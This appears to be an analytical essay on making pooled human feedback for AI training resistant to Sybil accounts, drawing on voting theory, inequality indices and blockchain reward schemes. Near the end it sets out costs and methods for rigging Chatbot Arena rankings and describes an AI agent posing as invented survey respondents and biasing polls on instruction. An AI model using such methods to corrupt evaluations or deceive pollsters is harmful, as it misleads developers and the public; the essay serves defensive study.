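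Some raters may have no stable ranking. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* changed the majority's harmfulness judgement on 18.6 percent of prompts. These annotators make the data less reliable, but the pooling rule still has to deal with raters who have clear preferences.

Many paid annotators probably don't care which policy their feedback produces. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that, without monitoring, annotators will answer at random to save effort. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic and ideologically motivated labelers. A developer who cannot tell these groups apart needs a rule that works for raters who care about the policy.

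**Whatever others report.** This is the easiest premise to relax. An and Du describe neural networks that learn auction rules, with a penalty for "regret", the most that a participant could gain by lying. Training measures regret on sampled cases and can underestimate it if the search for profitable lies is too weak. A developer could extend the search to include extra accounts, but the guarantee would still be only statistical. Such guarantees are harder to achieve against Sybils than against lies, because one false report rarely matters in a large pool, while a person with free accounts can keep adding reports until the outcome changes.

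Most voters see the whole ballot, but some platforms choose which prompts or answers a rater sees, which makes it harder to target a question. The argument still applies. If the platform assigns comparisons at random, the pipeline is a voting rule that uses only part of each ranking and adds some randomness. If Ana has one of 100 accounts and opens 20 more, her chance of receiving any particular comparison rises from 1 percent to 17.5 percent (21 in 120). Chatbot users who write their own prompts can target a question directly.

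A trained language model also chooses at random among possible answers, so its policy is a lottery and the theorems about lotteries apply. They allow few rules that give raters no reason to lie or create extra accounts. For example, following a randomly chosen account in each conversation would still reward extra accounts.

### A default for each feature

When raters vote on a single scale, adding copies of a default to their votes makes the median Sybil-proof. A developer could try the same with each feature of a reward model. The analysis of this rule below is an inference from voting theory, not a published result about reward learning.

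Suppose the developer can adjust features independently and knows every account's weights exactly. For n accounts, the developer adds n − 1 zeros to the reported weights for each feature and takes the median. If all the reported weights are positive, the median is positive and the developer turns the feature up. If all are negative, the median is negative and the developer turns it down. If accounts disagree about the direction, the median is zero and the feature stays at its default level.

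This rule is fully Sybil-proof and satisfies participation. It treats each feature like the two-answer veto, except that a change in either direction needs unanimity, so extra accounts cannot remove anyone's objection. Because rewards are weighted sums and the developer can adjust features separately, a rater cannot benefit by giving up one feature to gain another.

As with the veto, a single dissenter can block any change. The rule can also leave everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose links, jokes and emoji are all off by default, and three raters each want a different pair of them. Each rater gains 1 for each adopted feature they want and loses 1 for an adopted feature they don't want. Every feature has one opponent, so the developer adopts nothing and everybody gets 0. If the developer adopted all three, everybody would get 1.

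A cleverer deterministic rule cannot fully solve this problem. Todo, Okada and Yokoo (2019) state in *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* that no anonymous rule for three or more on/off features is both Sybil-proof and Pareto efficient, even if raters care equally about every feature. Pareto efficient here means that no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Their proof assumes the outcome stays within a ring of six combinations, which is not always true, but a direct argument gives the same result.

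Suppose eight raters each want a different one of the eight possible combinations of links, jokes and emoji, and the rule adopts none of these features. (If it adopts some, we can swap "on" and "off" for those.) In any smaller pool, a rater could open accounts for the missing combinations and make the rule adopt nothing. A Sybil-proof rule must therefore always give each rater an outcome at least as close to their ideal as adopting nothing.

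If a fourth rater who wants only links joins the three who each want a pair, the outcome can differ from the fourth rater's ideal in at most one feature and from the others' ideals in at most two. The rule can then adopt no features, links with jokes, or links with emoji. Pareto efficiency rules out adopting no features, because links with jokes is better for one rater and worse for nobody. So the rule adopts a pair that includes links, which is what one of the original three wants. That rater could have opened the fourth account as a Sybil, so the rule must adopt the same pair when only the original three take part.

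If the fourth rater wants only jokes, the same reasoning shows that the original three must get a pair that includes jokes. If the fourth wants only emoji, the pair must also include emoji, but no pair can include all three.

The default rule is also no longer exactly Sybil-proof when the developer has to estimate weights. Suppose the estimate for an honest account has the wrong sign 5 percent of the time. If Ana is the only person who dislikes jokes, her objection has a 5 percent chance of being missed. A second honest account with independent errors reduces that chance to 0.25 percent, so she gains by opening one. Errors can also create false objections. If 50 people all like jokes, there is about a 92 percent chance that at least one estimate wrongly shows a dislike.

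### Paying for truthful feedback

Developers could also change raters' incentives with money. Park and colleagues propose charging each rater for the harm that their feedback does to others, a method known as a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. In its standard form, accounts report how much each outcome is worth to them, and the developer chooses the outcome x* with the highest total. Account i then pays

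max_x Σ_{j≠i} b_j(x) − Σ_{j≠i} b_j(x*),

where b_j(x) is the value that account j reports for outcome x. This is the difference between the highest total the others could have had and the total they actually get. With one account per person, telling the truth is always a best strategy.

Extra accounts break this guarantee. Suppose A is worth $10 to Ana, while B is worth $15 to everyone else combined. If she claims that A is worth $16, A wins, but she has to pay $15. If she makes the same claim from two accounts, A wins $32 to $15, and neither account pays anything because A would still win without it.

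Another approach, peer prediction, pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, which is useful when nobody can check the truth. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) designs such payments for comparisons so that honesty is a rater's best strategy if the others are honest too. But one person behind several accounts can make them agree without being honest. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that for a large class of these schemes, honesty never pays strictly more than certain forms of collusion, in which everyone swaps the labels in the same way. Matching raters at random makes it less likely that two of Ana's accounts are compared, but it becomes less effective as her share of the pool grows.

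These schemes usually assume that raters care only about the payment, as *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out. *Infochain* (2019) shows that large enough payments can outweigh an outside reason to lie, but larger payments also make it more profitable to run several accounts that agree.

*Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (2021) describes a scheme that tries to discourage participants from splitting into several identities. Each participant puts down a deposit, and a larger deposit raises their reward more than proportionally but their voting weight less than proportionally. Suppose the reward is the square of the deposit and the weight is its square root. Someone who splits a deposit of 100 into four deposits of 25 reduces their total reward from 10,000 to 2,500 but doubles their weight from 10 to 20. This deters people who want money, but people who want influence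 may accept the smaller reward.

Paying raters for correct answers to test questions, whose answers are already known, is less vulnerable to extra accounts because one account's pay doesn't depend on another's answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) tested this kind of payment with 90 annotators, who received a bonus if they answered all the test questions correctly. Someone with ten accounts has to do the work ten times to earn ten bonuses. But the bonus only rewards accuracy on test questions, so a rater who recognises them can answer them correctly and still lie about their preferences, such as whether a chatbot should make jokes.

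## Where the comparison with inequality indices holds and fails

Economists who measure inequality online have the same problem as a developer who pools feedback. They want to know how much each person owns but often know only how much each account holds. Bitcoin addresses, for example, don't match people one-to-one, because bitcoin.org advises users to take a new address for every payment they receive. Critics have still called Bitcoin more unequal than any human society because it scores 0.88 out of 1 on a standard measure of inequality.

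*Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can both withstand such splitting and respond to inequality as economists expect. The theorem looks much like the impossibility results for voting rules, and part of its proof carries over to pooling rules. But because opinions differ from money, a pooling rule has more options than an inequality measure.

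### How an inequality index works

An inequality index turns a list of amounts into one number. Formally, it is a continuous function I that accepts a list x = (x₁, …, x_k) of non-negative amounts, for any number of accounts k. The best-known index is the Gini coefficient:

G(x) = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2k Σ_i x_i)

The numerator adds up the gaps between all pairs of accounts, counting each pair twice. The denominator scales the result so that G is 0 when all accounts hold the same amount and close to 1 when one account in a large group holds everything. For the list (15, 5), the gap is 10, so the numerator is 2 × 10 = 20. The denominator is 2 × 2 × 20 = 80, which gives a G of 0.25.

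Economists usually want an index to satisfy four axioms:

- Scale independence: multiplying every amount by the same positive number changes nothing, so the choice of currency doesn't matter.
- Population insensitivity: joining a list to an exact copy of itself changes nothing. The lists (5, 10) and (5, 10, 5, 10) are equally unequal.
- Symmetry: the order of the accounts doesn't matter, so (5, 10) and (10, 5) get the same value.
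- The transfer principle: if a richer person gives money to a poorer one and remains at least as rich, the index must fall.

The Gini coefficient satisfies all four. For example, if the owner of 15 gives 3 to the owner of 5, the list becomes (12, 8) and G falls from 0.25 to 0.1. Only the transfer principle has much to do with inequality, since an index that always equals 7 satisfies the other three.

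Splitting money between accounts can raise or lower the Gini coefficient. If two people own 10 each, the coefficient is 0. If one of them splits the money into accounts of 9 and 1, the list becomes (10, 9, 1) and the coefficient rises to 0.3. If two people instead own 15 and 5, the coefficient is 0.25. If the richer one divides the money equally among three accounts, the list becomes (5, 5, 5, 5) and the coefficient falls to 0. An economist who suspects that some accounts are Sybils therefore cannot treat the measured coefficient as either a minimum or a maximum for the true one.

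All indices that satisfy the four axioms agree on the direction of change in each of these two examples. Yaish and colleagues attribute the rise in the first example to the transfer principle, but that principle compares only lists of equal length, so the argument needs the other axioms too. Copying (10, 10) three times and (10, 9, 1) twice gives two lists of six accounts, and the first can then be rescaled to the same total as the second. Transfers from rich to poor turn the second list into the first, in which all accounts are equal, so the second must have the higher value. A similar argument covers (15, 5) and (5, 5, 5, 5).

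### Why only the total survives

In Yaish and colleagues' model, each person owns a hidden amount and may split it among any number of visible accounts, whose balances add up to that amount. An index is Sybil-proof if its value stays the same however people split their amounts.

No Sybil-proof inequality index satisfies the transfer principle. Suppose one person owns everything, an amount of 1, and can split it between two accounts as (0.9, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5). A Sybil-proof index must give both lists the same value as (1). But the lists could also describe two people with one account each. A gift of 0.4 from the richer to the poorer would then turn (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5), and the transfer principle requires the index to fall. The index depends only on the list, so it cannot meet both requirements.

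An index also can't be Sybil-proof if it meets a much weaker requirement, namely that it is zero when everybody has the same amount and positive otherwise. Such an index is positive for two people who own 5 and 10. If the richer one splits the 10 into two accounts of 5, the list becomes (5, 5, 5) and the index drops to zero.

The same reasoning shows that the Sybil-proof indices are exactly the continuous functions of the total. Any list with a total of 20 could belong to one person who owns 20, so a Sybil-proof index must give (10, 10), (19, 1) and (5, 5, 5, 5) the same value as (20). Conversely, splitting never changes the total, so every continuous function of the total is Sybil-proof.

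Yaish and colleagues call these indices "sum-dependent", but their printed definition is slightly too strong. It requires two lists to have the same value if and only if they have the same total. The "only if" part excludes constant indices, which give every list the same value, yet they prove that the always-zero index is Sybil-proof. The characterization is correct if "sum-dependent" means only that lists with equal totals have equal values.

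Total wealth meets this definition, but it measures how rich a group is, not how its members divide the money. An index that meets the definition and is also scale independent or population insensitive must be constant. Under scale independence, doubling everyone's wealth leaves the index unchanged, so it cannot depend on the total. Under population insensitivity, suppose one person owns 20 and splits it into (10, 10). Sybil-proofness requires the index to stay the same after the split, and population insensitivity requires (10, 10) to have the same value as (10). A total of 20 therefore gets the same value as a total of 10, which gets the same value as 5, and so on towards zero. Since the index is continuous, every total gets the value of zero wealth. The Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices are therefore not Sybil-proof.

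### One record, two populations

The parallel with pooled feedback is easy to draw.

| Measuring inequality | Pooling feedback |
|---|---|
| Each person's true wealth | Each rater's true preferences |
| Amounts held in accounts | Ballots sent from accounts |
| Value of the index | Chosen answer or trained policy |
| Symmetry | Anonymity |
| Transfer principle | Majority responsiveness |

Both impossibilities arise because different populations can produce the same record. The list (0.9, 0.1) may describe one person or two, just as three votes for answer A may come from three people or from Ana using three accounts. Any rule based only on the record must therefore treat honest strangers and Sybils the same way when their records match.

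The last row of the table is a looser match. Majority responsiveness and the transfer principle both depend on how reports are spread over accounts, which Sybils change. They are also the main reasons to use a vote or an inequality index, since few people would want a vote that ignores how many people support each option, or an index that ignores transfers from rich to poor.

A Sybil-proof pooling rule need not be as empty as a Sybil-proof index, mainly because the two fields define "Sybil-proof" differently.

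### Observing and deciding

A Sybil-proof inequality index must stay the same when somebody splits their wealth across accounts, but a Sybil-proof pooling rule may change the outcome as long as the person who opened the extra accounts does not prefer the new one. Voting theorists can use this weaker condition because ballots record which outcomes voters want. You can't tell from an account's balance whether its owner would like measured inequality to be high or low.

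If a pooling rule had to be as immovable as the index, only constant rules would be left. Suppose Ana votes for A from the only account in the pool, then opens a second account and votes for B. The outcome would have to stay the same. It would also have to stay the same if Ben had started with the second account, voted for B, and then opened the first account and voted for A. Both cases end with the same two ballots, so a lone vote for A and a lone vote for B would have to produce the same outcome. The same argument works for any two collections of ballots. The usual definition avoids this because it only requires that people not gain from opening extra accounts, and Ana, who wants A, does not gain if her own vote for B turns a win for A into a coin toss.

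We can also give the index the milder condition. Suppose everyone wants measured inequality to look low, and we require only that no split can lower the index. An index can then satisfy the transfer principle too. One example is the number of accounts plus the Gini coefficient. Every split adds at least 1 to the number of accounts, and the Gini coefficient can never fall by that much. A transfer from rich to poor lowers the Gini coefficient without changing the number of accounts. This is not a sensible measure of inequality, because a million people with equal wealth would score a million, but it shows that the short proof depends on the stricter condition that splits never change the index.

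The usual indices fail even the milder condition. Any index that satisfies all four axioms falls when (15, 5) becomes (5, 5, 5, 5) and rises when (10, 10) becomes (10, 9, 1), so it fails whether people want it to be low or high.

The stricter condition has the advantage of covering people with no interest in the result. Someone may split money among shell companies to avoid tax, or among Bitcoin addresses for privacy, and distort the Gini coefficient without intending to. A Sybil-proof pooling rule does not protect against people who open multiple accounts without caring about the outcome.

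### Dividing a fortune and adding an opinion

Someone who owns 20 coins and opens a second account can fill it only by moving coins from the first, so their total stays at 20. Ana's second ballot takes nothing away from her first. Sybils therefore inflate the total number of ballots, so a pooling rule cannot safely use that total the way an index can use total wealth.

Yaish and colleagues also assume that the recorded amounts are true. They compare the person computing the index to a tax auditor who knows how much money there is but not whose it is. This assumption is reasonable for Bitcoin, where the software rejects payments of coins that don't exist. If people could invent wealth in their extra accounts, the total would be unreliable too, and only constant indices would be Sybil-proof. Feedback is closer to this case, because no similar check stops an account from reporting a preference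 that nobody holds. Sybil-proof pooling rules don't have to be constant, but only because their results are allowed to change when someone adds accounts.

People can also transfer wealth and compare amounts of it. When one person gives another 3 coins, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains. Ben cannot give Ana part of his preference for B, and the ranking A, B, C is neither larger nor smaller than B, A, C. The transfer principle therefore has no true counterpart for rankings, and a proof that depends on moving 0.4 from one account to another cannot be adapted to them step by step.

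The parallel still fails when reward models attach numbers to preferences, because adding those numbers across raters assumes that one unit of reward matters equally to everyone. The raters' comparisons cannot establish this. Raters can also inflate the numbers by exaggerating, whereas the inequality model assumes there are no false amounts.

### What is left in each case

A Sybil-proof inequality index can depend only on the total, whereas a pooling rule that satisfies participation and is proof against duplicate votes can depend only on the set of distinct ballots, by the lemma about repeated ballots. Both are crude summaries, but the set of ballots contains some information about what people want.

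When raters vote between two answers, a pooling rule can still tell unanimous support for either one from disagreement, as Conitzer's neutral lottery does for each pair it draws. Unanimity is safe to use because extra accounts can only add ballots. A rater who opens another account can break other people's agreement, but can't create agreement by removing someone else's objection.

Wealth has no equivalent of unanimity, because someone with enough money to split can produce any pattern in the list. A single person can create or destroy even perfect equality, which might seem the natural candidate. The owner of 15 created it by splitting the money into three accounts of 5.

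Symmetry follows from Sybil-proofness in both settings, but a pooling rule must also satisfy participation. For an index, if one person owns the total, that person can produce the list in any order, so every order must get the same value. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show why a pooling rule needs participation, using a rule that adopts one particular voter's least favourite alternative whenever that voter takes part, and otherwise keeps a default. Nobody gains by sending the same ballot again under that voter's name, because doing so would bring about the outcome they like least. The rule is therefore proof against duplicate votes, but it depends on who sends which ballot. It fails participation because that voter would do better to abstain.

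Both settings also lose sensitivity to differences in number. The index cannot distinguish (10, 10) from (19, 1), and the pooling rule cannot distinguish a 99–1 vote from a 1–99 vote. For inequality the loss is total, because the index is meant to measure only how money is divided. For feedback the loss is severe but partial. It shrinks as raters agree more often, and nothing is lost on a question that every rater answers the same way.

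### When influence depends on something scarce

Feedback behaves much more like wealth if an account's influence depends on a resource that owners have to divide among their accounts, such as hours of work or a stake (money locked up as a deposit). Opening a second account doesn't give the owner more of either.

The inequality theorem applies directly to a developer who wants to know whether a few raters dominate a dataset. In the earlier example, Ana supplied 300 labels and nine other people supplied 20 each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.525 for labels per account. If Ana spreads her 300 labels evenly over ten accounts, the coefficient drops to about 0.10, and the dataset looks balanced even though she still supplied most of the labels. Switching to another index doesn't help, because by the theorem every index that responds to transfers has the same weakness.

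Deciding how much influence each account should get is a different problem, and the closest results come from research on Bitcoin. Bitcoin miners are computers that compete to solve hash puzzles like those Douceur considered as tests of identity. The first to solve a puzzle adds a block of transactions to the public record and collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the total computing power.

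Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, proved that a protocol must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin if it satisfies three axioms: miners are anonymous, they have no incentive to consolidate, and they have no incentive to pose as several miners.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved a similar theorem that explicitly requires the system to pay out the whole reward. A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose Ana has three identical machines, and Ben and Chloe have one each. If Ana registers each machine under its own account, symmetry gives each of the five equal accounts a fifth of the reward. Ana can get three fifths by splitting, so the scheme must give her at least that much when she uses one account. If it gave her more, three separate owners of one machine each could do better by merging into a single account like hers,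 so she must get exactly three fifths.

Chen and colleagues also describe schemes that satisfy only some of the axioms. The table applies two of them to Ana's three machines.

| Reward in proportion to | Ana's share with one account | Ana's share with three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 60% | 60% |
| Square of computing power | 82% | 60% |
| Square root of computing power | 46% | 60% |

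The square-root scheme is more generous to small miners, but miners can gain by splitting. The squares scheme is Sybil-proof, but it rewards miners for merging. Sybil-proofness here means, as in voting theory, that nobody gains by splitting, so it still allows schemes that favour the largest miners. If miners must not gain by merging either, a group of machines must earn the same total reward however their owners split or merge them, which is close to the strict condition on inequality indices.

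Designers of blockchain organisations have tried something like the square-root scheme for votes. In these organisations, people vote with tokens that they hold in digital wallets, and under square-root voting a wallet with 10,000 tokens casts 100 votes. Its owner can move the tokens into 100 wallets of 100 tokens each and cast 1,000 votes. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, proved that this problem affects every rule that bases votes only on a wallet's balance. If a wallet with m tokens casts f(m) votes, someone with a tokens can cast at least

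⌊a/m⌋ × f(m)

votes, where ⌊a/m⌋ is a/m rounded down. As long as some balance gives a wallet any votes at all, a large holder's voting power grows at least in proportion to their wealth. The discount for large holdings then applies only to honest people who keep their tokens in one wallet. Bennett and colleagues recalculated 50 past votes in five organisations and found that, under square-root voting, optimal splitting would have multiplied an attacker's votes by between 1,172 and 4,039.

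For AI feedback, these results support giving every hour of work or unit of stake the same weight, much as weighting by label does. The drawback, again, is that someone with six free hours counts six times as much as someone with one. This is easier to defend when paying people than when deciding how a chatbot should behave.

Even a fixed supply of hours doesn't make every pooling rule Sybil-proof, because a person with several accounts can send a different report from each. Suppose the developer uses a Borda count in which each account sends one ranking and its points are multiplied by the hours it worked. Five raters have one hour each. From best to worst, three of them rank C, B, A and two rank B, C, A. Ana has six hours and ranks A, B, C.

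| Ana's reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C from one account | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| A, C, B from one account | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| Three hours of each, from two accounts | 12 | 10 | 11 |

With one account, Ana has to put either B or C second, and whichever she chooses wins. With two accounts, she can divide the second-place points between them, and A wins. The developer could remove this advantage by letting users divide each account's hours among several rankings. Ana could then do everything with one account that she can with two, although she would still gain by misreporting her preferences.

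Leshno and Strack also conclude from their theorem that no reward rule can meet all their conditions if miners dislike risk. This result, too, has a parallel in feedback. A proportional lottery gives such miners a reason to merge, because they value a small regular income more than a rare large prize. Chen and colleagues regard the popularity of mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power and share the rewards, as strong evidence that most miners dislike risk.

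Suppose a developer draws one hour of work at random and adopts the favourite answer of the rater who worked it. A rater gains nothing by splitting into several accounts, since that creates no extra hours, but two raters can gain by naming the same answer. Say Ana and Ben each supplied a tenth of the hours and have different favourites, which each values at 1. Both value answer C at 0.8 and every other answer at nothing. If nobody else names C or either of their favourites, each has a one-in-ten chance of getting their favourite, worth 0.1 on average. If both name C instead, they have a one-in-five chance of getting it, worth 0.16 on average to each. Chen and colleagues can remove miners' incentive to merge by paying each miner a fixed fraction of every reward instead of drawing a winner. A developer who trains one model for everybody cannot do the same, because the chosen answer cannot be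 divided among the raters.

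## Rules for when each extra account has a cost

When accounts are free, a neutral Sybil-proof vote between two answers has to toss a coin if even one rater dissents. Wagman and Conitzer found that even a small cost in money or effort for each extra account, such as solving a CAPTCHA, brings back something close to majority rule in a large pool, as long as raters don't share the cost.

### How much one more vote can count

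In their model, raters choose between answers A and B. A rater gets a value of 1 if their favourite wins and 0 otherwise. They assume everybody already has an account, so the first vote is free and each further vote costs c. Since winning is worth 1, c is the cost of an extra vote as a fraction of what winning is worth to the rater. If Ana would pay $100 for A to win and an extra account costs her $15, her c is 0.15.

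Let P(a, b) be the probability that A wins with a votes for A and b votes for B. A rater who already votes for A will open another account only if it raises this probability by more than c. So a neutral rule that satisfies participation is Sybil-proof exactly when

P(a + 1, b) − P(a, b) ≤ c, for every a of at least 1.

The best rule follows almost directly. Neutrality requires a fair coin toss when the votes are tied. Starting from a tie with at least one vote on each side, each further vote for A can add at most c to A's chances, so a lead of L votes can bring A's probability to at most 1/2 + cL. Wagman and Conitzer's rule always gives the leader that maximum:

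- If all votes are for the same answer, that answer wins.
- Otherwise, the leader wins with probability 1/2 + c × (the leader's votes − the other side's votes), or for certain if this exceeds 1.

Unanimity can be an exception because the inequality limits only a person's second and later votes. A dissenter breaks unanimity with their first vote, and extra accounts can't remove anyone's objection.

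With c = 0.15, a 3–2 vote gives the leader a 65 percent chance. At 5–1 the formula gives 1.1, so the leader wins for certain. If the vote is tied at 2–2 and one of A's supporters opens another account, A's chance rises from 50 to 65 percent. That increase is worth 0.15 to the supporter, the same as the cost of the account.

No neutral Sybil-proof rule that satisfies participation gives the leader a better chance of winning than this one, at any vote count. The rule is also anonymous, strategyproof and Pareto efficient. It only partly satisfies majority responsiveness, because a close majority is not certain to win. At 3–2, the less popular answer still wins 35 percent of the time. If c is at least 1/2, a one-vote lead guarantees a win, and the rule becomes ordinary majority rule.

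Close votes are rare in a large pool. The rule leaves the result to chance only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), which for c = 0.15 means three votes or fewer, however many people vote. If each rater is equally likely to prefer A or B, which makes close votes as common as possible, the rule picks the minority's answer about 6 percent of the time with 101 raters, 2 percent with 1,001 and 0.2 percent with 100,001. With free accounts, this failure rate approaches one half as the pool grows, but Wagman and Conitzer prove that under this rule it approaches zero.

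The developer only needs to know a lower bound, c, on what an extra account costs any rater. That cost is measured relative to what winning is worth to the rater, so the most motivated rater determines c for everyone. If accounts cost $15 and one company would pay $150,000 for A to win, c is 0.0001. A vote of 600 to 400 then gives the leader only a 52 percent chance of winning. The first vote also has to be free. If people must pay to register before they can vote, some will do better by staying away, so the rule no longer satisfies participation.

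Wagman and Conitzer extend the rule to three answers, but they assume that raters care only whether their favourite wins and that every answer gets at least one vote. Oddly, a vote for one answer can also help another under the extended rule. With c = 0.3 and votes of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, A is certain to win, but one more vote for C gives B and C each a chance of about 3 percent. For four or more answers, they found no general formula, only an upper bound on the leader's chances and a way to compute good rules case by case. These results don't cover raters who have a real second choice, as most people comparing chatbot answers would.

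### When supporters share the cost

In the earlier 2–2 tie, with c = 0.15, neither of A's supporters gains by opening an extra account alone. If both open one, the vote becomes 4–2 and A's chance rises from 50 to 80 percent. Each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15.

To prevent this, the rule has to make each vote count for less as the group behind it grows. If a supporters split the cost of one more vote, each pays only c/a, so that vote may raise A's chances by at most c/a. The best rule of this kind still follows a unanimous vote. Otherwise, when A leads, its probability of winning is

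1/2 + c/b + c/(b + 1) + … + c/(a − 1), up to a maximum of 1.

The table compares the two rules for c = 0.15.

| Votes for A and B | A's chance if nobody shares costs | A's chance if supporters may share costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2–2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3–2 | 65% | 57.5% |
| 4–2 | 80% | 62.5% |
| 5–1 | 100% | 81.25% |
| 5–0 | 100% | 100% |

A larger pool no longer makes the majority's choice more likely to win. When both sides have many votes, A's probability of winning is close to 0.5 + c × ln(a/b), where a and b are the votes for A and B, so it depends on the ratio of the votes and not on the size of the lead. If c is 0.1 and two thirds of a large electorate prefer A, A wins about 57 percent of the time and B wins 43 percent. Wagman and Conitzer prove that with this c, and support for A anywhere between one third and two thirds, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40 percent of the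 time. If c is 0.01, it does so at least 49 percent of the time. By the same approximation, if c is 0.1 and B has at least one vote, A would need about 148 times as many votes as B to be certain of winning.

Raising c doesn't turn this rule into majority rule either, since a large enough group can share any bill.

The requirement is probably too strict for most questions about how a chatbot should behave. It assumes that all the supporters can make a binding agreement and compensate whoever opens the accounts. A thousand strangers who like short answers would find that hard to organise, and each would prefer the others to pay. A fan community or a trade association could do it more easily, so a developer has more reason to worry about questions where such groups share an interest.

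### When the number of accounts is random

A designer who can't make extra accounts unprofitable may still be able to judge how much they distort a result. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* (Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer, 2012) treats the number of accounts each voter holds as a random draw. The designer can influence the distribution, for example by adding a CAPTCHA, but cannot limit everyone to one account. For votes between two alternatives, the paper gives a criterion for comparing these distributions and a statistical test for evaluating the outcome of an election that may include false accounts.

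An example shows why the distribution matters. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people prefer A and 450 prefer B, everyone votes the same way from all their accounts, and the answer with more votes wins. In each row of the table, people hold two accounts on average, so about half of all accounts are Sybils. The last column gives the chance that A leads by at least 200 accounts when people are evenly split.

| Accounts per person | Chance that A wins | Chance of a misleading 200-account lead |
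|---|---|---|
| Everyone holds 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 90% hold 1 and 10% hold 11 | 98% | 2% |
| 99% hold 1 and 1% hold 101 | 74% | 31% |

The average number of accounts per person is therefore of very little use to the designer on its own. The important quantity in a large pool is the average divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies from person to person. Stopping a few people from running a hundred accounts each does more good than stopping many people from opening a second one. A lead of 200 accounts is good evidence of a real majority in the second row but weak evidence in the third.

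This only works if the number of accounts people hold is unrelated to which option they prefer. If A's supporters are keener and open more accounts, the vote overstates A's support, and collecting more votes makes the designer more confident in the wrong answer. Waggoner and colleagues assume that each voter's number of accounts is drawn independently, but a strategic rater would open more accounts when the vote looks close. The designer also has to learn the distribution of accounts per person, perhaps by investigating who owns a small sample of accounts.

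### What a vote costs on a public leaderboard

The most useful evidence about c in practice comes from Chatbot Arena, the public ranking of AI models, where visitors vote without knowing which models they are comparing. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, worked with the site's developers to estimate what it would cost to change the ranking. Their formula is

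cost = (accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + one-off cost.

An attacker takes an action by voting on a comparison or by looking at one and skipping it. The number of accounts the attacker needs is the number of actions divided by the maximum allowed per account, rounded up.

In simulated attacks on a record of about 1.7 million votes from 477,000 users, raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, while raising the 129th-ranked model by four places took 381. Casting the 3,127 votes required viewing about 206,000 comparisons, because the site chooses the models at random and the favoured one seldom appears.

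Huang and colleagues estimate that manipulating the ranking would cost about $440 if Chatbot Arena had no defences, nearly all of it spent once, on learning to recognise which model wrote an answer. That averages about 14 cents for each of the 3,127 votes, but c is the cost of one more vote, which is almost nothing once the attacker has spent the $440. Chatbot Arena already had several safeguards, and its developers knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

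The formula shows how each defence raises the attacker's cost. Requiring visitors to log in with an email address, phone number or social media profile raises the price per account. Most honest visitors already have one of these, so their first account stays free, as Wagman and Conitzer's model requires. Limiting the actions per account forces the attacker to obtain more accounts. For example, if each account could view only 100 comparisons, the attack above would need 2,060 accounts. A CAPTCHA adds a cost to every action.

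The defence that costs an attacker the most is to ignore or down-weight questions that somebody has asked before. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would add about $2.20 to the attacker's cost per action. Over 206,000 comparisons, that comes to roughly $450,000, or $145 per vote.

We can put these prices into Wagman and Conitzer's rule, although a ranking of more than a hundred models is not a vote between two answers. Suppose a company would gain $100,000 if a developer chose answer A. At $145 per vote, c is about 0.00145, and the rule always follows the majority once the lead reaches 345 votes. At 14 cents per vote, the lead would need to be about 355,000. In a pool of several thousand people, the rule would work well with the defence, but without it the result would be close to a coin toss.

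Huang and colleagues also tested detecting suspicious accounts by comparing their votes with those of ordinary users. This caught attackers who voted at random when their favoured model was absent, but not those who voted according to the public ranking. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking would expose these attackers too, but it would also mislead everyone else.

Attackers can also get more influence from each comparison. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* points out that the site fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can still help a third. In its simulations, 20,000 new votes raised a model by about four places if the attacker voted only when that model appeared, and by about ten if the attacker used every comparison. A filter that discarded surprising votes reduced the gain to six or seven places. Such a filter works however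 many accounts the attacker uses, but it also discards honest votes from people with unusual tastes, which makes the pool less representative.

A larger pool raises the cost of an attack, but only roughly in proportion to the pool's size. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, November 2026) reported simulations on a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes were enough to move many models up two or three places, and 10,000 moved some models by as many as 20. The number of votes needed for a given rise grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

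Fleisig and colleagues found that an attacker can raise a model's ranking with honest votes. Some models rose by up to 15 places when honest votes were added on questions in a language they handle unusually well. Tests for dishonest voting would miss this, so the researchers suggest grouping similar questions and giving each group equal weight. They also suggest that sites might have to require verified logins to counter false votes, which would force an attacker to coordinate many people. This would make attacks harder for a lone attacker than for an organised group that can share the work.

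All three studies simulated attacks without changing the live rankings, so they show how many votes an attack would need but not how many would have got past the site's defences.

### AI agents as cheap raters

CAPTCHAs and attention checks discourage extra accounts by taking up a person's time. They lose that effect if a program can do the same work cheaply. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that filled in surveys as an invented person with a consistent age, income and education. The agent passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, and newer models are far more capable.

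The agent could also follow instructions to bias a poll. Westwood argues that such agents could turn survey fraud from a labour-intensive business into one that is easy to expand. In AI feedback, one person could then run many accounts with different habits and writing styles without writing or rating anything themselves.

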